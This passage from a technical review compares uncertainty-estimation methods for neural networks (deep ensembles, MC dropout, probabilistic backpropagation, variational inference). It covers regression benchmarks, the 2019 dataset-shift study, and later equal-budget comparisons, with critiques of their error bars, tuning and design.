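| Anchored ensemble, noisy measurements | 0.67 | 2 |

The plain ensemble has the right uncertainty about the difference, which nobody measured, but does not account for the noise in the sum. A linear model has no separate solutions for random starts to reach, so this example shows the role of the prior alone.

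Very wide networks behave much like linear models during training. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) used this in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* to study whether ensembles sample from a Bayesian posterior. Earlier work had found that, in the infinite-width limit, a standard ensemble trained on squared error does not sample from any Bayesian posterior, because training adjusts every layer but the random starting function has only the variance contributed by the last layer. He and colleagues added to each network an untrained random function that supplies the missing variance. Each trained member is then an exact posterior draw in that limit, and they proved that the ensemble's predictions become more cautious.

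Other variants make the members interact. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, train all the networks together with the update

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\epsilon\left(\nabla\log p(w_i\mid D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{w_i}k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $k$ is close to 1 for similar networks and close to 0 for distant ones. The first term moves each network towards higher posterior probability and the second pushes it away from its neighbours. As the number of networks grows without limit, their distribution converges to the posterior. But networks with very different weights can compute the same function, so D'Angelo and Fortuin also tried repulsion between the networks' outputs. On a curve with one input, this version came closer to HMC, while standard ensembles failed to show the uncertainty between clusters of data.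 Wilson and Izmailov's similar experiment had favoured standard ensembles, so their closeness to the posterior seems to depend on the details of the problem. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists further versions that apply repulsion to internal features or to input gradients.

Ensemble variants that provably converge to a well-defined distribution have not reliably predicted better than plain ensembles. Wild and colleagues tested two such variants, one that adds random noise to the updates and another that adds both noise and repulsion between members. On eight regression datasets, the plain ensemble had the best NLL on three, the noisy variant on three and the repulsive one on two. To explain this, they used a toy loss with 2,000 minima and an ensemble of only 20 members. With each method, 16 members ended alone in a minimum,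 because they were already far apart and the noise was too weak to move them elsewhere.

Newer variants explore the region around each member by starting a sampling chain from every trained network. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for wider use of sampling, cites experiments in which small ensembles of this kind beat much larger plain ones. Plain ensembles stop improving after a few members, and they don't measure the uncertainty around each solution, as sampling does.

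## Early comparisons on small datasets, 2015–2018

Many researchers who proposed an uncertainty method in these years tested it on the same ten regression datasets. Hernández-Lobato and Adams assembled this benchmark in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2015) to test their own method. The datasets range from 308 to 515,345 examples and cover subjects such as Boston house prices, concrete strength and the release years of songs.

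### The protocol

For each dataset, researchers use a network with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units, or 100 for the two largest datasets. They train it on a random 90% of the examples and test its predictions on the rest. They average the results over 20 random splits, but use only five for the protein data and one for the songs. Some test sets are tiny, with just 31 examples each for the yacht data.

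The two standard scores are root mean squared error (RMSE) and negative log-likelihood (NLL). RMSE measures how far the predicted values are from the true ones and does not account for uncertainty. NLL can be negative in regression because it uses a probability density, which can exceed 1.

Hernández-Lobato and Adams's method, probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), gives every weight an independent Gaussian, as Bayes by Backprop does. It calculates the mean and variance of each layer's signals by formula instead of sampling weights. PBP needs no tuning, whereas Graves's variational method and ordinary training each needed 30 trial runs per split to find good settings. On the Boston data, PBP took 13 seconds and Graves's method took 1,035. PBP also had the better NLL on nearly every dataset. However, the variational baseline was weak, with an RMSE of 6.89 on yacht against 1.18 for an ordinary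 network.

### Dropout and ensembles enter the contest

Gal and Ghahramani ran MC dropout on the same benchmark in 2016. Dropout had a better NLL than PBP and Graves's method on all ten datasets, and PBP had a lower RMSE only on yacht. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then compared ensembles of five networks with the published figures for PBP and dropout. Lower is better in every column.

| Dataset | Examples | NLL, PBP | NLL, dropout | NLL, ensemble | RMSE, dropout | RMSE, ensemble |
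|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 506 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.41 | 2.97 | 3.28 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 3.16 | 3.04 | 3.06 | 5.23 | 6.03 |
| Energy | 768 | 2.04 | 1.99 | 1.38 | 1.66 | 2.09 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | −0.90 | −0.95 | −1.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Naval | 11,934 | −3.73 | −3.80 | −5.63 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Power plant | 9,568 | 2.84 | 2.80 | 2.79 | 4.02 | 4.11 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 2.97 | 2.89 | 2.83 | 4.36 | 4.71 |
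| Wine | 1,599 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Yacht | 308 | 1.63 | 1.55 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.58 |
| Songs | 515,345 | 3.60 | 3.59 | 3.35 | 8.85 | 8.89 |

The ensembles had the best NLL on eight datasets, but their RMSE was worse than dropout's on eight. On the energy dataset, the ensemble's NLL was 0.61 lower than dropout's, so it typically assigned about 1.8 times as much probability density to the true value.

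Dropout beat PBP by small margins. Gal and Ghahramani used low dropout rates, 0.05 and 0.005, because their networks were small. At a rate of 0.005, all 50 hidden units stay on in 78% of passes. When the two researchers repeated the Boston experiment without dropout, the NLL rose from 2.46 to 2.59, close to PBP's 2.57.

The ensembles also had a more flexible noise model than the dropout networks, because each member learned a variance for every input. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' appendix makes it possible to separate the effect of this noise model from that of averaging. On energy, a single network with a learned variance had an NLL of 1.61, already well ahead of dropout, and averaging five networks lowered it to 1.38. On naval, the single network scored −5.65 and the ensemble −5.63, so averaging contributed nothing to the largest gain in the table.

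Disagreement between networks was a poor substitute for a noise estimate. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks on squared error and used only the spread of their predictions as the variance, the negative log-likelihood on the Boston housing dataset was 17.28. On the song dataset, 80% prediction intervals contained only 20% of the true values.

Lakshminarayanan et al. (2017) suggested that deep ensembles had a worse RMSE on some datasets because they were trained on negative log-likelihood (NLL), which lets a network raise its predicted variance where the fit is poor instead of improving the fit. An ensemble trained on squared error had a lower RMSE than the NLL-trained ensemble on the energy dataset (1.61 against 2.09) but a higher one on yacht (2.78 against 1.58).

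### The error bars

The standard errors in Gal and Ghahramani's first published table were 4.5 times too large. They corrected the table in October 2016, changing the standard error of the RMSE on Boston from 0.85 to 0.19. The original figures were probably standard deviations, since the standard deviation of 20 results is $\sqrt{20}\approx4.47$ times the standard error of their mean.

The final version of the ensembles paper still gives ± 0.85 for dropout on Boston. The ± 1.00 in the ensemble's own result, 3.28 ± 1.00, also looks like a standard deviation, while the PBP column has standard errors. A reader who checks whether the ranges overlap will therefore dismiss some real differences as noise. On concrete, the RMSE is 5.23 ± 0.53 for dropout and 6.03 ± 0.58 for the ensemble. If both ranges are read as standard errors, the gap is about one standard error of the difference. Dividing both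 by $\sqrt{20}$ makes it more than four. The same adjustment increases the ensemble's lead in NLL on yacht from 1.5 standard errors to more than six. The NLLs on Boston, 2.41 and 2.46, are tied on either reading.

The correction thus strengthens both the ensemble's wins on NLL and its losses on RMSE. Even the smaller errors are somewhat understated, because the 20 test sets come from the same few hundred examples and overlap. A reviewer of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' paper for NIPS 2017 asked whether the bold figures in the table marked statistically significant differences.

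### How long each network trained

Hernández-Lobato and Adams trained every method for 40 passes through the data, because they were also comparing speed. Later researchers often trained a new method until it stopped improving, then compared it with published results from short runs. In *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018) found that this mismatch affected four papers. A matrix-Gaussian method had been compared with dropout results from short runs, and two further methods had been compared only with the matrix-Gaussian method. A sampling method had been compared with short runs of PBP and Graves's method.

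Mukhoti and colleagues trained dropout networks for 4,000 passes on nine of the datasets and searched for the best dropout rate and noise precision. The NLL fell from 1.99 to 1.21 on energy and from 1.55 to 1.25 on yacht. The tuned networks had the best NLL of any method on Boston, concrete and wine. Mukhoti and colleagues concluded that elsewhere dropout was second only to a matrix-Gaussian version of PBP, but in their own results it came third in NLL on energy, naval and protein. Gal, a co-author, had an interest in dropout doing well, though the longer runs agree closely with an experiment that he and Ghahramani had already added to their 2016 paper.

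The number of weight updates also differed, because it depends on minibatch size as well as the number of passes. On energy, Hernández-Lobato and Adams updated the weights after every example, or about 27,600 times. Gal and Ghahramani made about 8,800 updates in their final training run, with 400 passes and minibatches of 32. Each member of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ensemble made only about 280, with 40 passes and their usual minibatch of 100. The small number of updates may be another reason for the ensemble's high RMSE on energy, where Hernández-Lobato and Adams's ordinary network had reached 1.10.

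The next table gives NLL results for two datasets. The last three rows come from Foong and colleagues, who used one hidden layer of 50 units and tuned each method on held-out data.

| Method | Passes through the data | Energy | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graves's variational method | 40 | 2.39 | 3.44 |
| PBP | 40 | 2.04 | 1.63 |
| Dropout, 2016 | 400 | 1.99 | 1.55 |
| Dropout, 2018 | 4,000 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
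| Ensemble of five | 40 each | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| One ordinary network | up to 100 | 1.02 | 2.30 |
| Mean-field inference | up to 2,000 | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| Linearized Laplace | up to 400 | 0.82 | 1.01 |

Graves's method came last and the mean-field inference of 2019 came near the top, although both use the same family of distributions. The later method had better gradients and longer training, which explains the gap. On the energy dataset, a single tuned network with one fitted noise level beat the ensemble of five. The rows differ in noise model and tuning procedure, so they cannot be used to rank the methods, but they show that the training set-up could matter more than the choice between dropout, ensembles and variational inference.

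In *Neural Network Ensembles and Variational Inference Revisited* (2018), Tomczak, Swaroop and Turner also criticized the ensembles paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues for changing the model and the inference method at the same time. In their own comparison, variational inference outperformed ensembles of ordinary networks, and ensembles of variational networks did better still.

### Random splits and gaps in the data

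Foong and colleagues' gap splits, which hold out the middle third of the examples along each input variable, reveal large failures that random splits miss. On the naval dataset, the NLL of mean-field inference rose from −6.04 with random splits to about 1,960 with gap splits. A Gaussian forecast gets an NLL that large when the true value lies some 63 standard deviations from its mean. The NLL of an ordinary network rose from −5.75 to 886, and that of linearized Laplace from −6.40 to 16.

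Variational inference with full correlations between weights was among the worst methods on the random splits of the naval dataset, with an NLL of −3.82. On the gap splits its NLL was 2.0, far better than the mean-field version's. The gap made little difference on most of the other datasets, probably because the held-out third was much like the rest. Foong and colleagues did not run dropout or ensembles on these splits.

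### Letters, objects and breeds of dog

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested classifiers on classes missing from the training data. They trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST digits, gave it letters in the same format from NotMNIST, and compared histograms of predictive entropy. Both ensembles and dropout had low entropy on digits. On letters, the ensemble's entropy rose quickly as they added networks, while dropout's rose much more slowly, and dropout still gave some letters predictions with almost no uncertainty. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

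In a second experiment, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on house numbers and tested them on CIFAR-10. Dropout was again more confident than the ensembles on the unfamiliar images. They also trained ImageNet networks only on dogs and tested them on everything else. Larger ensembles were less certain about the non-dogs, but this test did not include dropout.

The results were histograms, with no AUROC or other summary statistic. On MNIST, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1 after finding that 0.5 performed worse, so the comparison covers little of the range of possible dropout networks. One reviewer objected that the figures compared equal numbers of dropout passes and ensemble networks, although an extra pass takes far less computation than training another network. The reviewer also noted that ensembles still performed better with fewer members.

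### Ensembles on ImageNet

The largest experiment in the ensembles paper used the Inception network, a deep convolutional image classifier, on all ImageNet classes. Top-1 error is the percentage of images for which the most probable label is wrong, and top-5 error is the percentage for which the true label is not among the five most probable.

| Networks | Top-1 error (%) | Top-5 error (%) | NLL |
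|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 6.1 | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 5.3 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1 | 4.6 | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 4.4 | 0.789 |

Adding a second network cut the top-1 error by 1.7 percentage points, while going from five networks to ten cut it by only 0.4. The NLL followed the same pattern, which supports using five as the default. But Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested only ensembles here because they lacked the computing power to run other methods, so the table does not show whether dropout would have improved the results as much, or whether one larger network with the same total computation would have matched the ensemble.

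### Questions the benchmarks left open

By the end of 2018, no comparison on a large image dataset had included all three approaches. The small-dataset studies also had not scored the probabilities on blurred or noisy inputs. Results from a network with 50 hidden units and a few hundred examples are a poor guide to how the methods behave in an image classifier with millions of weights. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (Gustafsson, 2020) noted that the field still had no common evaluation framework and that earlier studies had given only partial insight. One of those studies, on labelling pixels and estimating depth in images, had tested only MC dropout and reported mostly qualitative results.

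The regression benchmark is still in use. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) compares Bayes by Backprop, MC dropout and deep ensembles with newer methods on 20 random 90/10 splits. All the networks have two hidden layers of 50 units and predict a noise variance for each input, which removes the difference in noise models that complicated the 2016 comparison. The paper also plots each method's average rank against the compute needed for a training step and for a prediction. Its test sets are random samples of the same data, so they do not test uncertainty in gaps in the training data.

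## The 2019 comparison under dataset shift

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues scored the probabilities of variational, dropout and ensemble classifiers on corrupted inputs, which the small-dataset studies had not done. They trained every method on clean data, then tested it on images and advertising records that differed increasingly from that data. They also ran tests on text and DNA from classes absent from the training data.

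### Seven methods and their tuning

Ovadia and colleagues compared a single ordinary network, the baseline, with the same network after temperature scaling, with MC dropout, with an ensemble of ten networks and with mean-field variational inference. They also tested last-layer dropout and last-layer variational inference, which need less computation because only the final layer is random and the rest of the network runs once per input.

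The 2019 comparison left out methods that also model the inputs, and separate detectors for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, because some of these need examples of the OOD data in advance and a fair comparison would be difficult. Gaussian processes were hard to train on millions of ads or a thousand image classes. As a last layer on CIFAR-10, a Gaussian process did no better than the two other last-layer methods.

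For the stochastic methods, the team averaged 300 random passes on digits, 128 on photographs and ads, and five on text. The ensemble always had ten members. These differences probably had little effect on the scores, because dropout, variational inference and ensembles all gained little beyond about five samples or members, although ensembles kept improving slightly up to 50.

Google's Vizier, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to pick the next settings, tuned the learning rate, minibatch size and dropout rate to get the best log-likelihood on clean held-out examples. The tuning therefore used no shifted data. The team did not tune the ImageNet models this way.

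On digits, the team applied variational inference to every layer, using Flipout. On CIFAR-10, the method needed special adjustments for the residual network. The team made only one layer in each residual branch variational, removed batch normalization, changed the activation function, fitted the width of the prior to the data and tuned the starting values carefully. The variational results on CIFAR-10 therefore come from a partly Bayesian network with a modified architecture.

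### The data

| Training data | Network | Damaged inputs | Inputs from unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Small convolutional network | Rotated and sideways-shifted digits | NotMNIST letters |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 20-layer residual network | 16 corruptions at five strengths | House numbers |
| ImageNet photographs | 50-layer residual network | The same 16 corruptions | None |
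| Newsgroup posts on ten topics | LSTM, a network that reads word by word | None | Posts on ten other topics; unrelated sentences |
| 37 million records of ads from the company Criteo | Network with three hidden layers | Randomly replaced categories | None |
| DNA from ten classes of bacteria | Convolutional network | None | DNA from 60 other classes |

None of the network's possible answers is right for the posts on other topics, so these posts belong with the unseen classes, although Ovadia and colleagues call them "shifted" data.

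The image corruptions came from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs that add noise, blur, snow, fog or compression artefacts to a photograph at five strengths, with some random variation, and asked researchers not to train networks on the corrupted images. By their figures, an ordinary 50-layer residual network mislabels 24% of clean ImageNet images. Its error rate varies widely between corruptions. Averaged over the five strengths, it is about 32% after brightness changes and about 71% after Gaussian noise.

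### Results on corrupted photographs

Ovadia and colleagues tested each method on 16 corruptions at five strengths, which gave 80 values of each score. They reported the quartiles of these values in an appendix. Lower is better in every column, so a quarter of the values are worse than the 75th percentile.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE, median | CIFAR-10 ECE, 75th percentile | CIFAR-10 Brier, median | ImageNet ECE, median | ImageNet ECE, 75th percentile | ImageNet Brier, median |
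|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.363 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.416 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.723 |
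| Last-layer variational | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.431 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.766 |

On CIFAR-10, the median ECEs of dropout and the ensemble differed by only 0.003, which is too small a gap to rank them because the tables give no spread over repeated training runs. On the milder corruptions the ensemble was slightly worse, with a 25th-percentile ECE of 0.031, against 0.021 for dropout and 0.022 for temperature scaling. This is probably because an ensemble's top probability is never higher than the average of its members' top probabilities, while its accuracy is usually higher than theirs, so it can be underconfident on easy images.

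Networks are overconfident on harder corruptions, so the ensemble's lower confidence improves its calibration. At the 75th percentile, the ensemble's ECE was 0.110 on CIFAR-10, against 0.174 for dropout. On ImageNet, the ensemble's ECE was about half of dropout's. The ensemble also had the best Brier score and NLL at every quartile on both datasets, partly because it was more accurate.

Dropout did worse on ImageNet than its ECE suggests. Its Brier score and NLL were worse than those of the ordinary network at all three quartiles, with a median NLL of 3.05 against 2.91. It beat temperature scaling on ECE but had a worse Brier score and NLL throughout, although Ovadia and colleagues wrote that dropout was consistently better. A NeurIPS reviewer suspected poor tuning, because dropout trailed the ordinary network even on lightly corrupted ImageNet images. In their published reply, the team said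 that they had kept all the networks the same size and that dropout may need a larger one.

Variational inference did better on CIFAR-10 than its reputation suggests. At the 75th percentile its Brier score was 0.604, worse than the ensemble's 0.572 but better than dropout's 0.633. On mild corruptions it was slightly worse than the ordinary network, at 0.250 against 0.243. The ImageNet results do not include it because the team could not get it to work on a dataset of that size.

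The last-layer methods hardly improved on the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, probably because every sample starts from the same features. Random weights in the final layer cannot reveal that noise has distorted those features. On ImageNet, last-layer dropout did somewhat better than the ordinary network on all three measures, despite the paper's remark that both last-layer methods did worse than that network on shifted data.

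The appendix also has two quirks that could mislead anyone who reuses its numbers. The CIFAR-10 table lists the ordinary network's NLL as 2.356 at the 25th percentile and 0.578 at the 75th. A 25th percentile cannot be higher than a 75th, and the ImageNet and advertising tables have the two in the right order, so the labels appear to be reversed. If so, the ordinary network's NLL on the hardest quarter of corruptions was above 2.356, which is worse than the 2.303 it would get by giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. The second quirk is that the main text defines the Brier score with a factor of $1/K$, which would limit scores on ten classes to at most 0.2. The tables contain higher scores, so they must leave the factor out.

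### Digits and ad clicks

The ranking was different on MNIST. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but by far the best Brier score on strongly rotated or shifted ones. It also had the highest entropy on letters, which most of the other methods labelled as digits with high confidence. Its confidence was the lowest in general, which helps when accuracy collapses, even if the method does not distinguish unusual inputs from normal ones. However, its high-confidence predictions were more often correct than those of any other method, so low confidence alone does not explain the result.

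In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), two reviewers asked why variational inference did well on digits and poorly elsewhere. The team cited difficulties with initialization, priors and optimization, and said that even "tremendous effort" had not produced competitive accuracy on CIFAR-10. They suggested that variational inference works when the network can describe the data almost perfectly, as on MNIST, where accuracy exceeds 99%. They promised to test this by shrinking the MNIST network, but the published paper does not include that experiment.

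On the Criteo data, the networks predicted whether a user would click on an ad. About a quarter of the examples were clicks. The team simulated shift by replacing each categorical feature with a random value with a fixed probability, which imitates categories that appear and disappear over time. The last row of the table below is calculated for a forecaster that always gives a 25% chance of a click.

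| Method | Brier, median | Brier, 75th percentile | NLL, median | ECE, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.385 | 0.409 | 0.788 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.391 | 0.416 | 0.829 | 0.113 |
| MC dropout | 0.373 | 0.393 | 0.577 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.366 | 0.395 | 0.552 | 0.100 |
| Variational inference | 0.512 | 0.512 | 7.479 | 0.254 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.379 | 0.403 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
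| Last-layer variational | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.633 | 0.127 |
| Always 25% | about 0.38 | about 0.38 | about 0.56 | about 0 |

Dropout had the lowest ECE here, and the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network. The ensemble had the best Brier score for most levels of shift, but dropout overtook it once more than 60% of the categories were random. At the median, the ensemble was only slightly better than the fixed forecast. At the 75th percentile every method was worse than the fixed forecast on both Brier score and NLL, although the networks, unlike the fixed forecast, could still rank some ads above others.

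Variational inference had the same scores at all three quartiles, so the damage to the inputs did not affect them. A model that always predicted "no click" with complete certainty would have a Brier score of about 0.50 and an ECE of about 0.25, very close to the scores in the table. Variational inference had apparently learned only to predict the more common answer, and the team dropped it from their plots.

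### Text and genomes

For text and DNA, Ovadia and colleagues mixed familiar and unfamiliar examples, discarded predictions below a confidence threshold and measured the accuracy of the rest. Every input from an unseen class counts as an error, so a method does well only if it gives such inputs low confidence.

Ensembles were clearly the best on both. On text, only the ensemble gave posts on other topics consistently higher entropy than posts on familiar topics. Temperature scaling hardly raised the uncertainty for the posts on other topics, and the two last-layer methods made more confident mistakes than the ordinary network.

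The bacterial classification task was harder. The classifiers identified about 80% of the familiar sequences correctly, but on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar sequences, even the best method was right on less than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

Temperature scaling beat the ensemble in one test on unseen classes, where it had the highest entropy on images of house numbers among networks trained on CIFAR-10. But it also flattens predictions for CIFAR-10 images. The ensemble had high entropy on house numbers and classified CIFAR-10 images more accurately.

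### Calibration on clean data did not carry over

One of the paper's two main lessons is that good calibration on ordinary test data is a poor predictor of calibration under shift. Temperature scaling is the clearest example. On CIFAR-10, its ECE was 0.022 at the 25th percentile, about the same as dropout's, but 0.180 at the 75th, much worse than the ensemble's.

A two-class example shows the cause. Suppose a network's two logits differ by 4 on clean images, which gives 98% confidence after the softmax, but its accuracy is 88%. A temperature of 2 halves the difference and lowers the confidence to 88%, so the network is calibrated. On blurred images, the difference before scaling shrinks to 3 and the accuracy drops to 65%. With the same temperature, the confidence is 82%, which is 17 points too high. Calibration on these images would require a temperature of about 4.8, which cannot be estimated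 from clean validation data.

In a January 2020 blog post, Jasper Snoek and Zachary Nado, two of the paper's authors, wrote that temperature scaling "often made things worse on shifted data". If this means worse than leaving the network alone, the paper's tables support it only for the ad clicks, where temperature scaling scored worse on all three measures at every quartile. On both photograph datasets it beat the ordinary network on every measure at every quartile. It takes little extra computation, but the improvement on those datasets was not enough to solve the problem of shift.

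Every method deteriorated as the shift grew. The ensemble's ECE on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.031 at the 25th percentile to 0.110 at the 75th, and its Brier score rose from 0.165 to 0.572. The Brier score inevitably rises when corruption hides the object in the picture, but ECE need not, since confidence could in principle fall as fast as accuracy. The ensemble came closer to matching confidence to accuracy than its rivals did, but it was still overconfident on heavily corrupted images.

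### Size and cost

A reviewer asked whether ensembles did better only because they had ten times as many weights. In response, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks on CIFAR-10. The wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but doubling the filters multiplies the weights in most layers by about four, so the wider networks still had less than half as many weights as the ensemble.

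The paper also reports how much computation and storage each method needs. In the next table, $m$ is the computation or storage for one full network, $d$ is the computation or storage for its last layer, and $k$ is the number of samples or members. The last two columns give the values for the photograph experiments.

| Method | Compute per prediction | Storage | Full passes per photograph | Copies of the weights stored |
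|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | $m$ | $m$ | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | $m$ | $m$ | 1 | 1 |
| Last-layer dropout | $m+d(k-1)$ | $m$ | Just over 1 | 1 |
| Last-layer variational | $m+d(k-1)$ | $m+d$ | Just over 1 | Just over 1 |
| MC dropout | $mk$ | $m$ | 128 | 1 |
| Variational inference | $mk$ | $2m$ | 128 | Up to 2 |
| Ensemble | $mk$ | $mk$ | 10 | 10 |

Temperature scaling also needs one run over the validation data to fit its one parameter. At prediction time, dropout as tested took nearly 13 times as much computation as the ensemble, though five forward passes per input would have given it most of its benefit. The ensemble needs more computation for training and more storage. On ImageNet, training its ten members took 900 passes through the training data, compared with 90 for a dropout network.

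### Limits of the design

The comparison held the architecture fixed and let the amount of computation vary, which suits the question of which method makes the most of a given network. It does not show whether an engineer with enough computation for ten training runs should train ten networks or one much larger network, and only the ensemble was given that much. The team applied temperature scaling to the single network but not to the ensemble or dropout, so it is unclear how much of the ensemble's lead would remain if every method were recalibrated in the same way.

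Most of the evidence on shift comes from artificially corrupted data. The team told reviewers that they chose the image corruptions because they could control how far the test images were from the training images. The resulting shifts are less realistic. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that a classifier's robustness to synthetic changes was at most a weak predictor of its robustness to the natural shifts then available. That result is not directly about the quality of uncertainty estimates, but it is a reason for caution about assuming the 2019 ranking holds at a new hospital or with a new camera. The scrambled ad categories are also a crude approximation of real change, and only the text and DNA tests used naturally occurring differences.

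Gillis and Trappenberg list the study among the "independent benchmarks" that made ensembles the standard. That overstates its independence, because Lakshminarayanan, one of its two corresponding authors, had co-written the paper that proposed deep ensembles. But the other, Snoek, had co-written the 2018 paper that the team cites for the last-layer methods, which did badly. The team also published the exceptions to the ensembles' lead, on digits and ad clicks.

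One reviewer thought the approximations caused the deterioration under shift, and expected exact Bayesian inference, such as HMC, not to suffer from it. All the Bayesian methods in the comparison were approximate, most of them crudely, so the team could not tell which faults came from the approximations and which from the posterior itself.

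## Comparisons since 2019: equal computing budgets, new shifts and larger models

Ovadia and colleagues recalibrated only the single network, gave ten training runs only to the ensemble, and tested photographs mostly with artificial damage. Later researchers changed each of these conditions, and the ensembles' lead held up much better under some changes than others.

### Trained on synthetic streets, tested on real ones

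Gustafsson and two colleagues compared ensembles with MC dropout on two tasks from self-driving research. In depth completion, a network receives a camera image and a sparse laser scan and predicts the distance at every pixel. In street-scene segmentation, it labels every pixel with a class such as road, car or pedestrian. They trained the depth networks on 18,930 computer-generated images and the segmentation networks on 2,975, then tested both on recordings from real streets, so the whole test set was shifted.

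They plotted each score against the number of forward passes, which was the same for both methods, and trained many networks to measure how much the results varied. One score measured whether the most uncertain pixels had the largest errors. A method can do perfectly on this score even if all its error bars are far too narrow, so they also measured calibration. For distances, they checked, for example, whether 90% intervals contained the true value for 90% of the pixels.

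Ensembles did better on both tasks. On depth, adding ensemble members improved calibration, while adding dropout passes made it worse. On segmentation, the ensemble's ECE fell steeply with the first few members, then levelled off as the ensemble went from overconfident to slightly underconfident, while dropout remained overconfident. Gustafsson and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.5 at positions borrowed from earlier work, and they concede that careful tuning might close the gap on a particular task. The comparison also equalizes only the number of passes at prediction time, and an ensemble of 16 still requires 16 training runs.

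### How many networks a method is worth

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, put the methods on a common scale. Their *deep ensemble equivalent* is the size of the deep ensemble that would match a method's score:

$$\mathrm{DEE}_m(k)=\min\{\,l\ge1:\ \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{ensemble}}(l)\ge \mathrm{CLL}_m(k)\,\}.$$

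Here $k$ is the number of samples that method $m$ averages, and CLL is the log-likelihood after temperature scaling. The temperature was fitted on half of the test set and the other half was scored, with results averaged over five random splits. On ImageNet, for example, 50 samples from one method reached an NLL of 0.830 and five separate networks reached 0.823, so the 50 samples were equivalent to 4.2 networks by interpolation.

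The scale is based on training 128 copies of each of four architectures on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 50 copies of a residual network on ImageNet. The table gives the equivalents for 100 samples, or 50 on ImageNet. Snapshot ensembles repeatedly raise and lower the step size during one long training run and save the weights at the end of each cycle. Cyclic Langevin sampling uses similar cycles, but adds noise to the updates and saves several sets of weights per cycle.

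| Method | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, wide residual network | CIFAR-100, wide residual network | ImageNet, 50-layer residual network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 33.8 | 100 | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| Cyclic Langevin sampling | 10.5 | 4.1 | 18.8 | – |
| SWAG | 4.6 | 3.3 | 6.0 | – |
| Mean-field variational inference | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| MC dropout | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | – |
| One ordinary network | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

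A hundred dropout passes through VGG16 did no better than one ordinary network. Only the final two fully connected layers had dropout, because adding it elsewhere made the results worse. Variational inference did poorly even though Ashukha and colleagues helped it by starting from a trained network and, on the CIFAR datasets, multiplying most of the complexity penalty by 0.0001 or less. On the residual networks, an ordinary network with temperature scaling usually matched both methods, so much of their apparent advantage in earlier comparisons may have come from a better temperature.

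The ranking changes if training compute is the main constraint. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, 100 snapshots took 4,000 passes through the training data, while the 34 separate networks needed to match them would have taken about 13,500. But the snapshots need 100 forward passes per prediction instead of 34. Ashukha and colleagues also point out that the snapshot score of 100 on the wide residual network suggests the separate networks there had not trained for long enough.

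Averaging one ImageNet network's predictions over 50 random crops and flips of each image lowered its negative log-likelihood (NLL) from 0.938 to 0.805. Ten separate networks without random crops reached the same NLL but required more training. Fifty separate networks, each with its own random crop, reached 0.739.

Ashukha and colleagues also objected to the common use of AUROC to score how well a method's uncertainty identifies its own mistakes. Each network makes different mistakes, so the scores come from different detection problems, and a less accurate network's problem may be easier. The objection does not apply to detecting OOD inputs, which are the same for every method. All their experiments used ordinary test images, so they confirm the ensembles' lead only on unshifted data.

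### Recalibrating an ensemble

Temperature scaling is more complicated for an ensemble than for a single network. Averaging the networks' predictions usually raises accuracy but never raises average confidence, so an ensemble of calibrated networks tends to be underconfident. For example, five networks that are each 90% accurate with 90% confidence might combine into an ensemble that is 92% accurate with 88% confidence.

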